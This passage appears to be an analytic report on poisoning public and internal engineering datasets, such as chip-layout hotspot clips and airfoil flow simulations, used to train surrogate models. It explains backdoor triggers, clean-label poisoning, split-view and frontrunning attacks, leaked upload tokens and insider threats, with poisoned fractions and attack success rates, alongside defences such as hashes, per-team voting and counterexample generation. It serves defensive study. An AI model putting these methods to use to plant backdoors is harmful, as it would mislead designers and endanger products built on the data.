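# Security risks of shared public datasets in machine-learning competitions and their use in industrial design

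## How competition datasets reach industrial design, and what poisoning is

In a machine-learning competition, a host publishes a dataset, teams train models on it, and the host ranks the models on records the teams have not seen. In engineering, the records usually come from simulations. A record might pair a piece of a chip layout with a label for whether it will print properly, or the outline of a wing with the airflow around it. Researchers keep using the datasets as benchmarks for years after the competition, other groups convert and republish them, and software vendors train models on similar public datasets. Many companies also keep their own shared datasets, which several teams add to over many projects.

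A model learns the right answers only from its training records, so anyone who can change those records can change its predictions. Security researchers call doing this deliberately data poisoning. The engineers who use the model may never look at the records. How much poisoning matters for industrial design depends on how much public data reaches design tools and what an attacker could gain by altering it.

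### The ICCAD 2012 chip layouts

Chip factories print circuits with light whose wavelength is much larger than the shapes they want to print. Neighbouring shapes interfere with each other, and some pieces of layout, called lithographic hotspots, tend to come out broken or short-circuited. Engineers can find hotspots by simulating the printing of each clip, a small window cut out of the layout, but simulating a whole chip takes a very long time. A hotspot detector is a model that classifies a clip as "hotspot" or "non-hotspot" almost instantly. Engineers then repair the places it flags and check the repairs by simulation.

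A hotspot detector saves time because full simulation can skip the areas it does not flag. Dempsey (2020), in *Litho hotspot analysis gets machine-learning turbocharge*, reported on a detector that Samsung Foundry and the design-software company Mentor had used on two test chips. It cut the area that needed full simulation to between 1% and 5% and found 90% of the potential problems on both chips. If such a detector misses a hotspot, full simulation will not catch it, because that area is never simulated in full.

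The best-known public dataset for this task comes from a contest at the 2012 International Conference on Computer-Aided Design (ICCAD). Torres (2012) explained in *ICCAD-2012 CAD contest in fuzzy pattern matching for physical verification* that the contest was held because full simulation was too slow to use at every stage of design, and faster methods did poorly on previously unseen patterns. The dataset has five parts, each with its own training and test clips. The fourth part has 4,547 training clips, of which only 95 are hotspots. Across all five parts, 1,303 of the 18,739 training clips are hotspots, so a detector has rather few hotspot examples to learn from.

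In *Machine Learning-Based Hotspot Detection*, Reddy, Madkour and Makris criticize the set, which they call the "de facto standard" for comparing detectors. Their very simple model found 98% of the test hotspots with almost no false alarms, performing about as well as the elaborate neural networks in the literature. On a harder test set that they built, two of those networks found only 68% and 77% of the hotspots. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Are Adversarial Perturbations a Showstopper for ML-Based CAD?*, point out that the contest data also come with neither the design rules nor the settings of the lithography simulation. This matters for security because an outsider who doubts a label cannot simply rerun the simulation behind it.

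### AirfRANS and the ML4CFD competition

Aircraft designers have the same trouble with slow simulation. A computational fluid dynamics program divides the space around a shape into many small cells and solves the equations of flow across them. This can take hours for one shape, which is too slow for comparing thousands. A surrogate model is trained to predict quickly what the simulation would compute. Engineers can use it to narrow down the shapes, then run the real simulation on the few that look best.

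Bonnet, Mazari and colleagues (2022), in *AIRFRANS*, made a public dataset for training such models. They used the open-source program OpenFOAM to simulate air flowing around airfoils (wing cross-sections) at various speeds and angles. OpenFOAM is the reference solver, meaning its results serve as the correct answers. They limited the dataset to 1,000 simulations because real design offices seldom have much data. According to IRT SystemX's *AirfRANS* page, each record is a cloud of points around the airfoil, and the model has to predict the air's velocity, pressure and turbulence at every point.

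From these fields one can compute the drag coefficient,

$$C_D = \frac{D}{\tfrac{1}{2}\rho U^2 A},$$

where $D$ is the drag force, $\rho$ the density of the air, $U$ its speed and $A$ a reference area. Bonnet and colleagues care less about the exact value than about the ranking: if a surrogate model puts the airfoils in the right order, the search ends at the same airfoil. An attacker could read that remark the other way round. To spoil a design search it is enough to swap the order of a few candidates.

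IRT SystemX, a French research institute, used part of AirfRANS for the ML4CFD competition at NeurIPS 2024, a large machine-learning conference. According to *NeurIPS 2024 ML4CFD Competition* (Yagoubi, Danan and colleagues, 2024), teams got only 103 training simulations, again to imitate the scarcity of industrial data, so each record made up about 1% of the training set. The OpenFOAM solver needed 1,500 seconds for a case that the organisers' baseline model handled in 2. A later paper with almost the same title (Yagoubi, Danan and colleagues, 2025) reports about 240 teams, 650 submissions, and a winning model some 163 times faster than OpenFOAM. The winner also got a higher overall score than OpenFOAM (84.7 against 82.5), but the score rewards speed, and OpenFOAM supplied the reference answers, so the higher score does not mean that the winner was more accurate. The paper's authors include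 people from Airbus, Safran's research centre and the simulation-software company Ansys.

### How far the data travel

Companies have an obvious motive to reuse public data because their own is so expensive to produce. Simulating a single hard flow problem can take thousands of processor hours, and a chip factory starting a new process has few finished designs to learn from. Only some of the reuse described below is documented, and the rest is conjecture.

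Two teams that both "use AirfRANS" may well be training on different files, because the dataset has been copied and converted. The AirfRANS documentation gives an open licence that lets anyone copy, change and republish the data on certain conditions. *PLAID* (2025), a paper on a common format for simulation data, offers three converted versions, one of them on new meshes, through the repositories Zenodo and Hugging Face. In November 2026, *Architecture-Aware Mixed Precision for Replica-Exchange Training of Geometry-Aware Neural Operators* used all 1,000 simulations after running them through another conversion program.

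Vendors are also known to use public engineering data, at least for cars. The chip company NVIDIA trained and evaluated a surrogate model of car aerodynamics on the public DrivAerML dataset (500 variants of a car), according to the model's Hugging Face card, *Transolver DrivAerML*. In the card, NVIDIA asks users to do additional testing with data from their own use case. NVIDIA offers another model, *DoMINO-Automotive-Aero NIM*, trained on 3,200 simulations, as a demonstration for early design evaluation. Its recipe for adapting that model, *DoMINO-Automotive-Aero NIM Fine-tuning*, uses the first 24 samples of DrivAerML as a worked example, so one bad record would be about 4% of the data.

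Judging from the documents, the tools closest to production are trained mostly on private data. Ansys advertises SimAI as learning from the customer's own simulation results. Foundries train hotspot detectors on patterns from the first few designs they manufacture in a new process, according to *On Improving Hotspot Detection Through Synthetic Pattern-Based Database Enhancement* (2020). The Samsung detector was trained on synthetic layouts. GlobalFoundries and Cadence (2021) announced a hotspot tool that was qualified for two manufacturing processes and used models GlobalFoundries had developed.

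The claim that ICCAD 2012 or AirfRANS data sit inside a tool that approves real chips or wings is therefore an inference, and probably not a safe one. By 2024, two of the people behind AirfRANS, Ahmed Mazari and Florent Bonnet, were in Ansys's SimAI team, as the author list of Yagoubi and colleagues shows. This shows where their expertise went, but not what data the product contains. It seems more plausible that public datasets influence industry indirectly, when an engineer chooses a method because it did well on contest data, tests a training program on that data, or adds public records to a small internal dataset. Only the last puts somebody else's records into a company's model. However, a company's internal dataset has the same weakness whenever many people can add to it and few check the additions.

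### What counts as poisoning

Data poisoning means deliberately altering training data so that a model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants. The poisoned fraction is the share of training records that the attacker has added or changed. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by several criteria. The two useful here are the attacker's goal and what the attacker changes in the records.

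A toy dataset of six airfoils, with invented numbers, illustrates this. A simple surrogate model predicts a new airfoil's drag by averaging the drag of the two records nearest in thickness.

| Thickness (% of length) | Drag coefficient from the solver | Drag coefficient after tampering |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0080 | 0.0080 |
| 10 | 0.0084 | 0.0084 |
| 12 | 0.0088 | 0.0088 |
| 14 | 0.0092 | 0.0078 |
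| 16 | 0.0096 | 0.0082 |
| 18 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |

With the solver's values, the model predicts a drag of 0.0082 for a 9% airfoil and 0.0094 for a 15% one, and the designer correctly picks the thinner one. With the altered values, the prediction for the 15% airfoil drops to 0.0080, and the designer wrongly picks that one. This is a *targeted error*, because the attacker changed two records and predictions for 9% and 11% airfoils are as accurate as before. An attacker who only wanted *general degradation* would shuffle the whole drag column. That does more damage but is much easier to notice, since a few new simulations would show that the model is useless.

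A *backdoor* is behaviour planted by poisoning that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, the *trigger*. Suppose an attacker adds a few thick airfoils whose rear edges all have the same unusual width, say 0.37 mm, and records a falsely low drag for them. A model that also takes rear-edge width into account will still predict well for normal airfoils, but it will predict low drag for a poor design with a 0.37 mm rear edge.

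*Clean-label poisoning* is a method that can serve several of these aims. Every altered record keeps its correct answer. In the toy case, the attacker would put the odd rear edge on thin airfoils and keep the drag that the solver computes for them. The model would learn to associate that edge with low drag, and would then predict lower drag for a thick airfoil with the same edge. Recomputing the records would not reveal the attack, because their labels are correct. In *Poisoning the (Data) Well in ML-Based CAD*, Liu, Tan and colleagues used correctly labelled clips to plant a backdoor in a hotspot detector.

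Real records are more complicated than the table suggests. The original AirfRANS files have no drag column. Drag is calculated from the pressure and velocity near the surface, so an attacker would have to change those fields to alter it. The converted versions in *PLAID* list drag as a separate number beside the fields, so an attacker could edit that number alone, but it would no longer match the fields.

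A small experiment shows why the difference between degradation and a backdoor matters to anyone who relies on test scores. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) trained simple classifiers on 8,000 images of handwritten digits and tested them on 2,000 others. One of these, a logistic regression model, got 90.05% right when trained on clean data. Its accuracy fell to 83.00% when they gave a random 20% of the training images wrong labels. To create a backdoor, they instead stamped a white three-by-three-pixel square in the corner of 20% of the training images and labelled all of these "0". Accuracy on ordinary test images was then 89.80%, so the clean error, meaning the error on ordinary inputs, rose from 9.95% to 10.20%, a change unlikely to prompt an investigation. But when they stamped the square on test images of other digits,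 the model classified 98.84% of them as "0". This percentage is the attack success rate, the share of test inputs containing the trigger on which the model does what the attacker intended.

The backdoor worked about as well at a poisoned fraction of 5%, the lowest tested. The pattern didn't always hold. Another classifier, a random forest, was hardly affected by the wrong labels, and in one backdoor test on pictures of clothing, accuracy did drop by 3.3 percentage points. The experiments used images of digits and clothes, a crude trigger and false labels, so the figures don't carry over to airflow or chip layouts. But in those fields too, a test set without the trigger cannot reveal what the model does when the trigger is present.

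### Honest errors and attacks on a finished model

Most bad data is unintentional. When Reddy and colleagues simulated ICCAD 2012 patterns again with newer lithography models, fewer of them counted as hotspots because the newer models flag only the more severe defects, so labels changed without any tampering. Their harder test set also included 164 hotspots unlike anything in the training data, and the two neural networks found 14% and 1% of these. To an outsider, a detector that misses nearly all hotspots of an unfamiliar kind could look like sabotage, but the cause here was a gap in the training data.

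A wrong label does the same harm whether someone entered it by mistake or as an attack, but mistakes and attacks differ in which records they affect. Mistakes occur where the process that produced the data is weak, and they often lower accuracy, much as the random wrong labels did in the digit experiment. An attacker can choose which records to corrupt so that the usual checks still pass. Passing ordinary quality control is therefore weaker evidence that a dataset is free of poisoning than that it is free of mistakes.

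Attacks on a finished model differ from poisoning because they leave the training data unchanged. Liu, Yang and colleagues imagined a vendor who wants to sell a flawed block of chip layout to a customer with a hotspot detector. The vendor adds small, permissible shapes to the layout until the detector no longer flags it. In their tests this worked up to 99.7% of the time, with changes to about 0.5% of the area on average. Inspecting the dataset would not have helped, because the detector was trained on untampered data. The vendor must search for a suitable change for each layout, and needs access to the detector or at least to its outputs. An attacker who has planted a backdoor can skip that search and reuse one trigger, but must first have tampered with the training data.

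### The public record

*Poison in the Well* (Lohn, 2021), a brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy institute at Georgetown University, was an early general warning about shared resources. Lohn argued that developers all draw on the same public datasets, ready-made models and code libraries, so one contaminated source can affect every product built on it. The real attacks in the brief were on software. In one, a volunteer took over a popular code library and altered it to steal Bitcoin. For datasets, Lohn used laboratory demonstrations and a hypothetical data collector who labels a fighter jet as a passenger jet. A year earlier, the chip-design researchers Liu, Tan and colleagues had used almost the same image of the well. They named two possible poisoners: the creator or host of a competition dataset, with the ICCAD 2012 contest as their example, and an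 insider who misuses legitimate access. They described an opportunity for poisoning and did not accuse the contest's organisers of wrongdoing.

Deliberate poisoning does happen outside the laboratory. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, described a campaign that asks website owners to feed faulty code to the crawlers that collect training data for language models. It was unclear how many owners would join, or whether AI companies could filter the material out. A news search in early December 2026 found no report of anyone poisoning an engineering dataset, public or internal. The search was limited, and even a thorough one would be weak evidence that no poisoning had occurred, because a good backdoor doesn't reduce a model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, and a company that found one in its own data would have little reason to announce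 it.

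## Finding out who could alter a dataset, and where

Liu, Tan and colleagues named two possible poisoners of a contest dataset, its host and an insider. Most datasets have more, because many people handle a record between the simulation that produced it and the training run that uses it. Whoever has to publish or accept the data can find these people by tracing one record from simulation to training.

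### Following one record

To find out who could alter a dataset, an analyst can draw every place where somebody stores, copies or rewrites a single record, such as the 57th airfoil in a competition. The drawing might start with a contractor whose computers run the reference solver. The contractor sends the results to the host, whose staff check them, trim them and decide which ones go into the hidden test set. The host then uploads the files to a platform as an archive. A university group converts the archive to a more convenient format and publishes its own copy. An engineer at a company downloads that copy, runs another conversion script, and saves the output in the folder from which the company trains its surrogate model. Scripts belong on the drawing too, because anyone who can edit a script that rewrites every record can alter any record.

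For each place, write down the answers to four questions:

1. Who can write here? The answer should come from the system's own list of permissions. People asked from memory tend to forget old accounts, automatic services and administrators.
2. What do they know? Someone who knows the test records and the type of model can choose changes that the tests will miss.
3. What could they gain?
4. What trace would a change leave, and could the same person erase it?

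The first three questions follow a standard scheme in security research, which describes an attacker by capabilities, knowledge and goal. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) uses this scheme to compare the attackers in academic papers with conditions in 271 practitioners' workplaces. The question about traces is added for people who look after data, who may have to work out months later what happened.

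To use a backdoor, an attacker has to alter the training data and later get the trigger into an input. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, 6.6% of practitioners said that third parties could access their training data, and only 4.7% said that third parties could also submit inputs to the finished model. It therefore helps to note beside each name whether that person can also submit designs to the tool. Someone who can't may still degrade the model or cause a targeted error. Design searches are a partial exception to the need for input access, because a search for low drag may reach a shape whose drag the model wrongly predicts to be low, even if nobody submits that shape.

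### Before the dataset is published

The contractor who runs the simulations is in the strongest position to alter the data, because nobody yet has anything to compare the results with. If the contractor writes a false pressure field, the host will publish it as the correct answer, and every later check that a copy matches the original will pass. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum from the Institute for National Security Studies in Tel Aviv, counts contractors and employees among the people who could slip a few poisoned records into a training set, but it gives no example from engineering.

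Symantec's *Fast16* describes a real case of falsified engineering simulations, though it did not involve training data. A sabotage program, whose oldest parts seem to date from around 2005, altered the output of two commercial simulation programs, but only when a simulation resembled the design of a nuclear weapon. According to SecurityWeek, it also spread to other computers on the same network so that repeating a calculation on a second machine would not reveal the sabotage. A dataset built from the affected simulations would have contained wrong answers labelled as correct, even if everyone on the project had been honest. The drawing therefore needs an entry for the solver and for whoever installs and updates it.

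The host's staff know more than the contractor because they choose the hidden test records. A staff member could alter training and test records in the same way, and models that learned the false answer would then score higher. Nobody has reported a case of this.

Some datasets also include records from outside contributors, and most internal archives include records from several teams. A contributor usually controls only their own records, but those can be a large share of a small dataset. The ML4CFD competition had 103 training simulations, so someone who supplied five of them would have controlled almost 5% of the training data.

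How realistic it is to poison a given fraction of a dataset depends on the dataset's size and who can alter it, which matters for a common criticism of the research. Grosse and colleagues found that attack papers usually assume too much about what an attacker can do. Of 16 poisoning papers covered by an earlier review, 13 altered between 10% and 30% of the training data, as did 20 of 32 backdoor papers. The practitioners seldom worked with data that an outsider could plausibly alter to that extent, and most took either none of their data or a great deal of it from public sources. The criticism is fair for large datasets and outside attackers. But 10% of the ML4CFD training set is only about ten files. In the fourth part of the ICCAD 2012 set, 10% would be about 455 clips. A contributor would struggle to add that many by hand unnoticed, but an administrator could change them with a short script.

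### Contest participants

Teams in a competition normally cannot alter the host's dataset, but they can alter their own entries and any extra data, ready-made models or "cleaned" copies that they share with others. A contest on Kaggle, Google's competition website, showed how far some teams will go. It was run for the Malaysian pet adoption site PetFinder.my, and teams had to predict how quickly pets would be adopted.

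The winning team scored 0.912 out of 1 and took the $10,000 top prize. Vice's *Data Science Community Rocked by Pet Adoption Contest Cheating Scandal* reports that the team had obtained the test answers, probably by scraping them from one of the two websites, and had hidden them in encoded form in its entry. To keep the score believable, the program looked up the true answer for only one pet in ten. The lookup ran through layers of functions with dull names such as "process". Without the answers, the entry would have scored about 0.43 and come roughly 100th. Kaggle disqualified the team. The team member Kaggle held mainly responsible said the motive was Kaggle's ranking points, not the money.

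The team cheated but did not poison any training data, and nobody else's model learned anything false. The case still shows that skilled participants will hide data in a contest entry to improve their ranking, and that the organisers may not notice. The fraud came to light nine months after the contest closed, when Benjamin Minixhofer, who had finished sixth, was helping PetFinder.my use the winning programs. A participant with the same motive could publish a corrupted "extra" dataset to handicap rivals. This is only conjecture, but a host who allows outside data should include the possibility on the drawing.

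### The hosting platform and stolen passwords

Once the archive is on a platform, anyone with the host's upload credentials can replace it. A credential is a password or an access token, which is a long string of characters that lets a program log in without a person present. People accidentally leave credentials in files, and those files sometimes end up in public datasets.

*Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026) describes a search of all 187 million files in Hugging Face's public datasets. Ayrey's company, Truffle Security, which makes software for finding leaked credentials, ran the search and found 221,303 different credentials that still worked, in 6,003 datasets.

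The headline figure says little about poisoning, because most of these credentials had nothing to do with publishing data or code. Many opened cloud accounts, databases or e-mail services. The ones that matter most here are those that let the holder change what other people download:

| What the credential allowed | Number found |
|---|---|
| Upload packaged software to Docker Hub | 318 |
| Write to Hugging Face | 237 |
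| Change any code the owner can change on GitHub | 223 |
| Administer an organisation on GitHub | 112 |
| Administer an organisation on Hugging Face | 70 |

One token can carry several permissions and so appear in more than one row. For example, the scan found 349 GitHub tokens, but its counts for four GitHub permissions, two of which are not in the table, add up to 575. Even if no tokens overlap elsewhere, the GitHub, Docker Hub and Hugging Face tokens in these categories make up less than half a percent of the total.

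That still leaves several hundred credentials that give access to other people's files. The GitHub and Docker tokens matter as well as the Hugging Face ones, because conversion scripts often live on GitHub and a Docker package can contain a whole solver. However, a token found in a dataset doesn't necessarily give access to that dataset. It gives access to whatever its owner could access, and Ayrey does not report how many of the tokens could alter a dataset that others train on, let alone an engineering one. When the team checked the cloud and database credentials, it looked only at descriptive information such as storage sizes, so nobody knows how many of those would have let a thief rewrite stored training data. Ayrey reports no case of poisoning through any of these tokens or credentials.

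An attacker can also use a dataset to attack the platform that processes it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an intrusion into part of the company's systems in July 2026 began with a malicious dataset, though the company found no evidence of tampering with public datasets. A competition host that automatically unpacks and converts files from strangers runs a similar risk on its own machines.

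### Links, snapshots and mirrors

The best-known study of how an outsider could get false records into a public dataset is *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023), which concerns images and text from the web. Most earlier papers simply assumed that the attacker could alter the data. This one describes two methods for doing so.

*Split-view poisoning* works on datasets that consist of a list of links. The publisher of a huge image collection often distributes only web addresses and captions and leaves each user to download the pictures, which can change after the list is released. If a website's owner stops paying for its domain name, anybody can buy the name and serve different pictures at the old addresses, so later users train on images that the publisher never saw.

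Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 a year would have been enough for an attacker to control at least 0.01% of the images in each dataset they studied. In LAION-400M, which has about 400 million images, that is about 40,000 images. They replaced 1,000 images in their own copy and trained a model on it, and in 60% of cases the model misclassified the image they had targeted. They also bought a few expired domain names and logged the requests without serving any images. During the period they analysed, people downloaded the datasets more than 800 times, and an attacker could have poisoned each of those downloads.

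*Frontrunning poisoning* works on datasets that come from regular snapshots of a source that many people can edit. Volunteers usually undo vandalism on Wikipedia quickly, but language models train on copies that Wikipedia makes twice a month. The copying runs through the articles in a fixed order, so an attacker can predict when it will reach a given page, in most cases to within about half an hour. A false sentence added just before that moment stays in the snapshot even if a volunteer deletes it from the live page soon afterwards. An edit succeeds if it comes before the copy and nobody undoes it in between. If $a$ is how far the attacker shifts the edit from the predicted time, the share of articles on which this works is at least

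$$A(a) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i \in D}\bigl(1 - r_i(a)\bigr)\bigl(1 - \ell_i(a)\bigr),$$

where $D$ is the set of articles, $r_i$ the probability that someone undoes the edit to article $i$ before the copy, and $\ell_i$ is 1 if the edit comes too late and 0 otherwise. An early edit raises $r_i$, and a late one risks $\ell_i = 1$. With the best choice of $a$, the result was 6.5% of English Wikipedia. The method costs nothing except effort, but the estimate leaves out Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing and its bans on offenders, so nobody would be likely to reach that share in practice. The team made no edits.

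The researchers also found no sign that anyone had used split-view poisoning in a real attack. They still had the original pictures for one dataset, where only one website fitted the pattern, and its new owner was just showing advertisements.

Both methods are much less of a threat to an archive like AirfRANS. The archive contains the simulation results, so an attacker would have to replace the archive itself instead of buying thousands of forgotten websites. A cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file's contents, will reveal the replacement because any change to the file gives a different code. This check works better for simulations than for web pictures, which websites constantly resize and recompress. When Carlini and colleagues downloaded one collection again after five years, 2.9 million of its pictures were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes.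 A solver's saved output has no reason to change, so a mismatch needs an explanation.

Fingerprints help only if someone checks them. Two older face datasets came with fingerprints, but for each dataset only one of the six most popular download scripts checked them. The study also assumes that the publisher is honest. If the contractor or the host altered a record before anyone computed the fingerprint, the altered record will still pass the check.

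Engineering datasets are not always fixed archives. If a host splits a very large dataset into links to files on several servers, split-view poisoning becomes possible. If a company copies its internal archive for training at midnight on the first of each month, any contributor can attempt frontrunning by making a malicious edit just before the copy. The remedy proposed for Wikipedia would also work here, which is to freeze the contents, allow at least a day for review, and only then release the copy.

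A fingerprint of the original archive can't confirm a copy in another format, because the conversion changes every file, so the user has to trust whoever made the conversion or repeat it. Ayrey describes a working cloud password that somebody had pasted into a chatbot. It ended up in a public collection of chatbot conversations, and then in about 18 further copies of that collection. A poisoned record could spread through mirrors in the same way. It would remain in those copies even after the host corrected the original, because the host would have no means of reaching the people who had them.

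### Inside the company

By the time a dataset reaches a company, an engineer has usually converted it, rescaled the values and perhaps multiplied the records by mirroring or rotating them. Hershkovitz points out that an attacker who controls these scripts, or the storage they write to, can add poisoned records at this stage, after the checks on the incoming data. Such changes are hard to spot because the scripts legitimately alter every record. But they leave the original files clean, so a company that has kept the download can run a trusted version of the script on it and compare the results.

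Most people who can write to an internal archive are colleagues with good reason to do so. Hershkovitz separates insiders with a grievance, who tend to cause obvious damage, from insiders recruited by a rival or a foreign service, who would aim for small, lasting damage. The distinction is sensible, though it rests more on general reasoning about insiders than on cases of poisoned archives. It means that a sudden drop in a model's accuracy is an easier problem than an employee whose additions look like everyone else's. Limiting who can write to each part of the archive is the main protection against both.

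### Would anyone bother?

There are good reasons to think that hardly anyone would poison a public engineering dataset. A thief can sell stolen designs, and a blackmailer can lock a company's files and demand money, but nobody gets paid directly for a wrong drag value in a public archive. The attacker would have to hope that the right company chooses the dataset, that the false records survive conversion, that the model learns them, and that an engineer then relies on the prediction without running the real simulation. The attacker might never find out whether the attack worked. Grosse and colleagues note that attackers in general, like defenders, weigh benefits against drawbacks, and 71.6% of the practitioners in their study said that third parties had no access to their training data.

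That last figure is only partly reassuring. It measures access by third parties, not by insiders. The practitioners worked in many industries, and a third of them were at companies with fewer than 50 employees, so chip and aircraft makers may well differ. Data that outsiders cannot reach can also come from public sources. Among those who said that nobody outside could reach their training data, about 17% took more than half of it from such sources.

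Insiders avoid most of the difficulties an outsider would face in altering a dataset. They already have access, know which model the company trains, and can often see whether a change has had its effect. Some would also have a motive, such as wanting a flawed chip layout they designed to pass. The culprit can easily explain away a false record as a mistake, and the record keeps affecting models trained on the data after the culprit leaves the company.

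States are harder to judge. Hershkovitz ranks them as the most likely poisoners, but the evidence is thin. Two of the memorandum's four prominent "real-world" cases, the web study by Carlini and colleagues and a study of doses of the blood thinner warfarin, were demonstrations by researchers. The sabotage program fast16 is better evidence of motive. Its makers had tailored it to as many as ten versions of the simulation software, which suggested to Symantec that they kept working on it for years. So someone patient and expert, presumably a government, thought it worthwhile to make another country's engineers get wrong answers without noticing. An attacker with that aim today might well consider altering the archive a surrogate model learns from.

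But Fast16 also supports the sceptics, because its makers directly attacked the simulation software on the target's own network. If they could do that, they had no need to alter a dataset and wait for someone to train on it. Poisoning would be attractive mainly where the target's solvers are well protected and its training data are not.

On balance, the sceptics seem right that sabotage of a public airfoil dataset is unlikely, and that ordinary mistakes or cheating are far more likely. They are less convincing about an internal archive with many contributors. In both cases, motive is the least reliable part of the drawing because it is a guess, while anyone can check permissions and logs. It makes sense to deal first with the places where one person could change many records without leaving a trace, however trustworthy that person seems.

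### Two filled-in examples

The first table covers an invented airfoil competition that resembles ML4CFD. The host publishes about 100 training simulations as one archive, and a company later trains a model on a copy that someone else has converted. Only the company's own engineer can both alter the records and choose what goes into the finished model. The worst gaps are at the beginning, where, if the run log were missing, the host could tell a false result from a true one only by repeating the simulation.

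| Place | Who can write | What they know | What they could gain | What trace a change leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation run | Contractor's engineers; whoever updates the solver | Settings and all results, perhaps not which records are for testing | Money saved by faking runs; payment from a third party | Input files and run logs, if the contract requires them; otherwise none |
| Checking and splitting | A few host staff | Everything, including the test answers | An advantage for a favoured team; payment from a third party | File history, if the host keeps one; none in an ordinary shared folder |
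| Entries and shared extras | Any registered team | Training records and their own scores | Rank, prize money, weaker rivals | Account name and uploaded files |
| Hosting platform | Host's account holders; thieves with their tokens; platform administrators | The public files | Influence on all later downloads | A new version and a new fingerprint, which someone has to compare |
| Converted copy | The group that published it | The public files and the conversion | Influence on users who prefer that format | Account name; the original's fingerprint is no help |
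| Company's download and script | The engineer; authors of the script | The engineer knows the model and its use; an outside author knows neither | For the engineer, a design that looks better than it is; for an outsider, little | Code history, and the untouched download if the company kept it |

The second table covers an invented chip company that trains a hotspot detector on a shared archive of clips from its design teams. The designers supply both the training clips and the layouts later submitted to the detector. Re-simulating a suspicious clip would expose a false label, but not clean-label poisoning.

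| Place | Who can write | What they know | What they could gain | What trace a change leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding clips | Every designer with upload rights | Their own layouts, and how the detector responds to them | Approval for a late or flawed layout | Name and date, unless the team shares one account |
| Labelling by lithography simulation | Simulation group; server administrators | Settings, and the limit that makes a clip a hotspot | Concealment of an error; revenge; outside payment | Job log; a repeat run would show a false label |
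| Clips from outside | Supplier or public source; the engineer who imports them | A supplier knows its own patterns but little about the detector | A supplier's block passes more easily | The delivered file and a note of the import, if anyone keeps them |
| Archive storage | Administrators; backup services; forgotten accounts | Where everything is, seldom what it means | Revenge; outside payment | Storage log, which an administrator may be able to delete |
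| Cleaning and copying scripts | Everyone who can change the code | Exactly how a clip reaches the detector | Thousands of altered clips from one edit | Code history; the stored originals stay clean |
| Final selection for training | The engineer who trains the detector; an automatic service | The model, the test clips and the date of the next run | A flattering test result, or a chosen blind spot | A saved list of the clips used; without one, none |

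## Judging the harm in chip design

In the invented chip company described above, designers supply the clips that train the hotspot detector and later submit their own layouts to it. Liu and colleagues studied what one dishonest designer could do in that position. This designer wants a layout with printing defects to pass but cannot influence the choice of model or the training run. Every clip the designer contributes must obey the factory's design rules and carry the label the lithography simulation gave it.

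### Hiding a hotspot

The experiments used layouts of an open-source circuit, drawn for a 45-nanometre process whose design rules are freely available, instead of the ICCAD 2012 contest clips. The researchers had to simulate every clip they altered, and the contest set lacks the settings needed to do so. Their training set had 104,855 hotspots and 72,363 non-hotspots. Hotspots made up 59% of it, compared with 7% of the contest's training clips, so these detectors had far more real defects to learn from than a contest entry would.

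To poison the set, the researchers copied non-hotspot clips and added a small metal shape at a fixed position. The same shape occurred elsewhere in the layouts, so it looked ordinary, and it sat far enough from the existing wires to leave the circuit working. They kept only the copies that the simulation still labelled non-hotspot. This gave 7,586 extra clips, a poisoned fraction of 4.1%. (The paper has 4.3%, because it divides by the clean clips alone.)

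A detector trained on the clean clips found 95% of the test hotspots and correctly passed 82% of the non-hotspots. The detector trained on the poisoned set was about as accurate on ordinary clips. But when the researchers tested it on 13,888 real hotspots that contained the shape, it passed 97% of them as harmless.

*Training Data Poisoning in ML-CAD* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2020) extended the experiment to other detectors and a second shape. A 13-layer neural network was more accurate on ordinary clips than the original nine-layer detector, but also more vulnerable to the attack. The attack success rate was 100% with either shape, against 96% and 97% for the nine-layer network. When the training set contained poisoned clips of both kinds, an attacker could use whichever shape fitted the layout, with up to 99% success. Three other kinds of network from the hotspot literature also learned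 the backdoor, with attack success rates of about 100%.

The researchers also varied the number of poisoned clips. Adding 0.05% as many poisoned clips as clean ones, or about 90, had almost no effect. The detector began to pass marked hotspots at 0.1% (about 180 clips) for one shape and 0.3% (about 530) for the other. At 3%, about 5,300 clips, the attack worked nearly every time. These thresholds are rough because the researchers trained only one detector for each amount. Making and checking one poisoned clip took 0.9 seconds, so a designer could produce all 5,300 in under two hours on a single processor. It would probably be harder to get thousands of clips into the archive without being questioned.

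### Why correct labels defeat a label check

A reviewer who simulated all 7,586 poisoned clips again would find every label correct, because each clip is a non-hotspot that would print properly. The clips mislead the detector because the attacker added the shape at the same position in thousands of non-hotspots but added it to no hotspots.

Training rewards a network for using any feature that predicts the label, even one unrelated to printing. In this training set, the shape predicts "non-hotspot" almost perfectly. No training clip contains both the shape and a defect, so nothing in training corrects the network for letting the shape outweigh the visible signs of a defect. Liu and colleagues call this a shortcut. The poisoned clips did not stand out in plots of the input data either.

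A company that knows who contributed each clip can reduce the risk by training a separate detector on each design team's clips and taking a majority vote. Liu and colleagues tested this with three hypothetical teams, one of which had a dishonest member. The vote cut the attack success rate from about 100% to between 7% and 15%, depending on the network and the shape. Total training time hardly changed, since each detector was trained on a third of the data. The vote works because two of the three detectors are trained without any poisoned clips. It would fail if the archive had no record of who contributed each clip, or if two of the teams had dishonest designers.

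### Supplying the missing counterexamples

The planted association lasts only while the training data contain no hotspots with the shape. *Bias Busters* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to add such hotspots without knowing what the shape is or who planted it.

For every training clip, they generated variants by moving a few edges by some nanometres, discarded those that broke the design rules, and simulated the rest. A tiny shift can make a good clip print badly, so a few variants of non-hotspots turned out to be hotspots. If the original clip was poisoned, such a variant contains the attacker's shape and is correctly labelled "hotspot". Training on it penalises the network for treating the shape as proof that a clip is safe.

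Very few variants change class in this way, about 0.4% of those made from clean non-hotspots. But the 2,194 poisoned clips in this experiment still produced 1,285 hotspots at the highest setting, and that was plenty:

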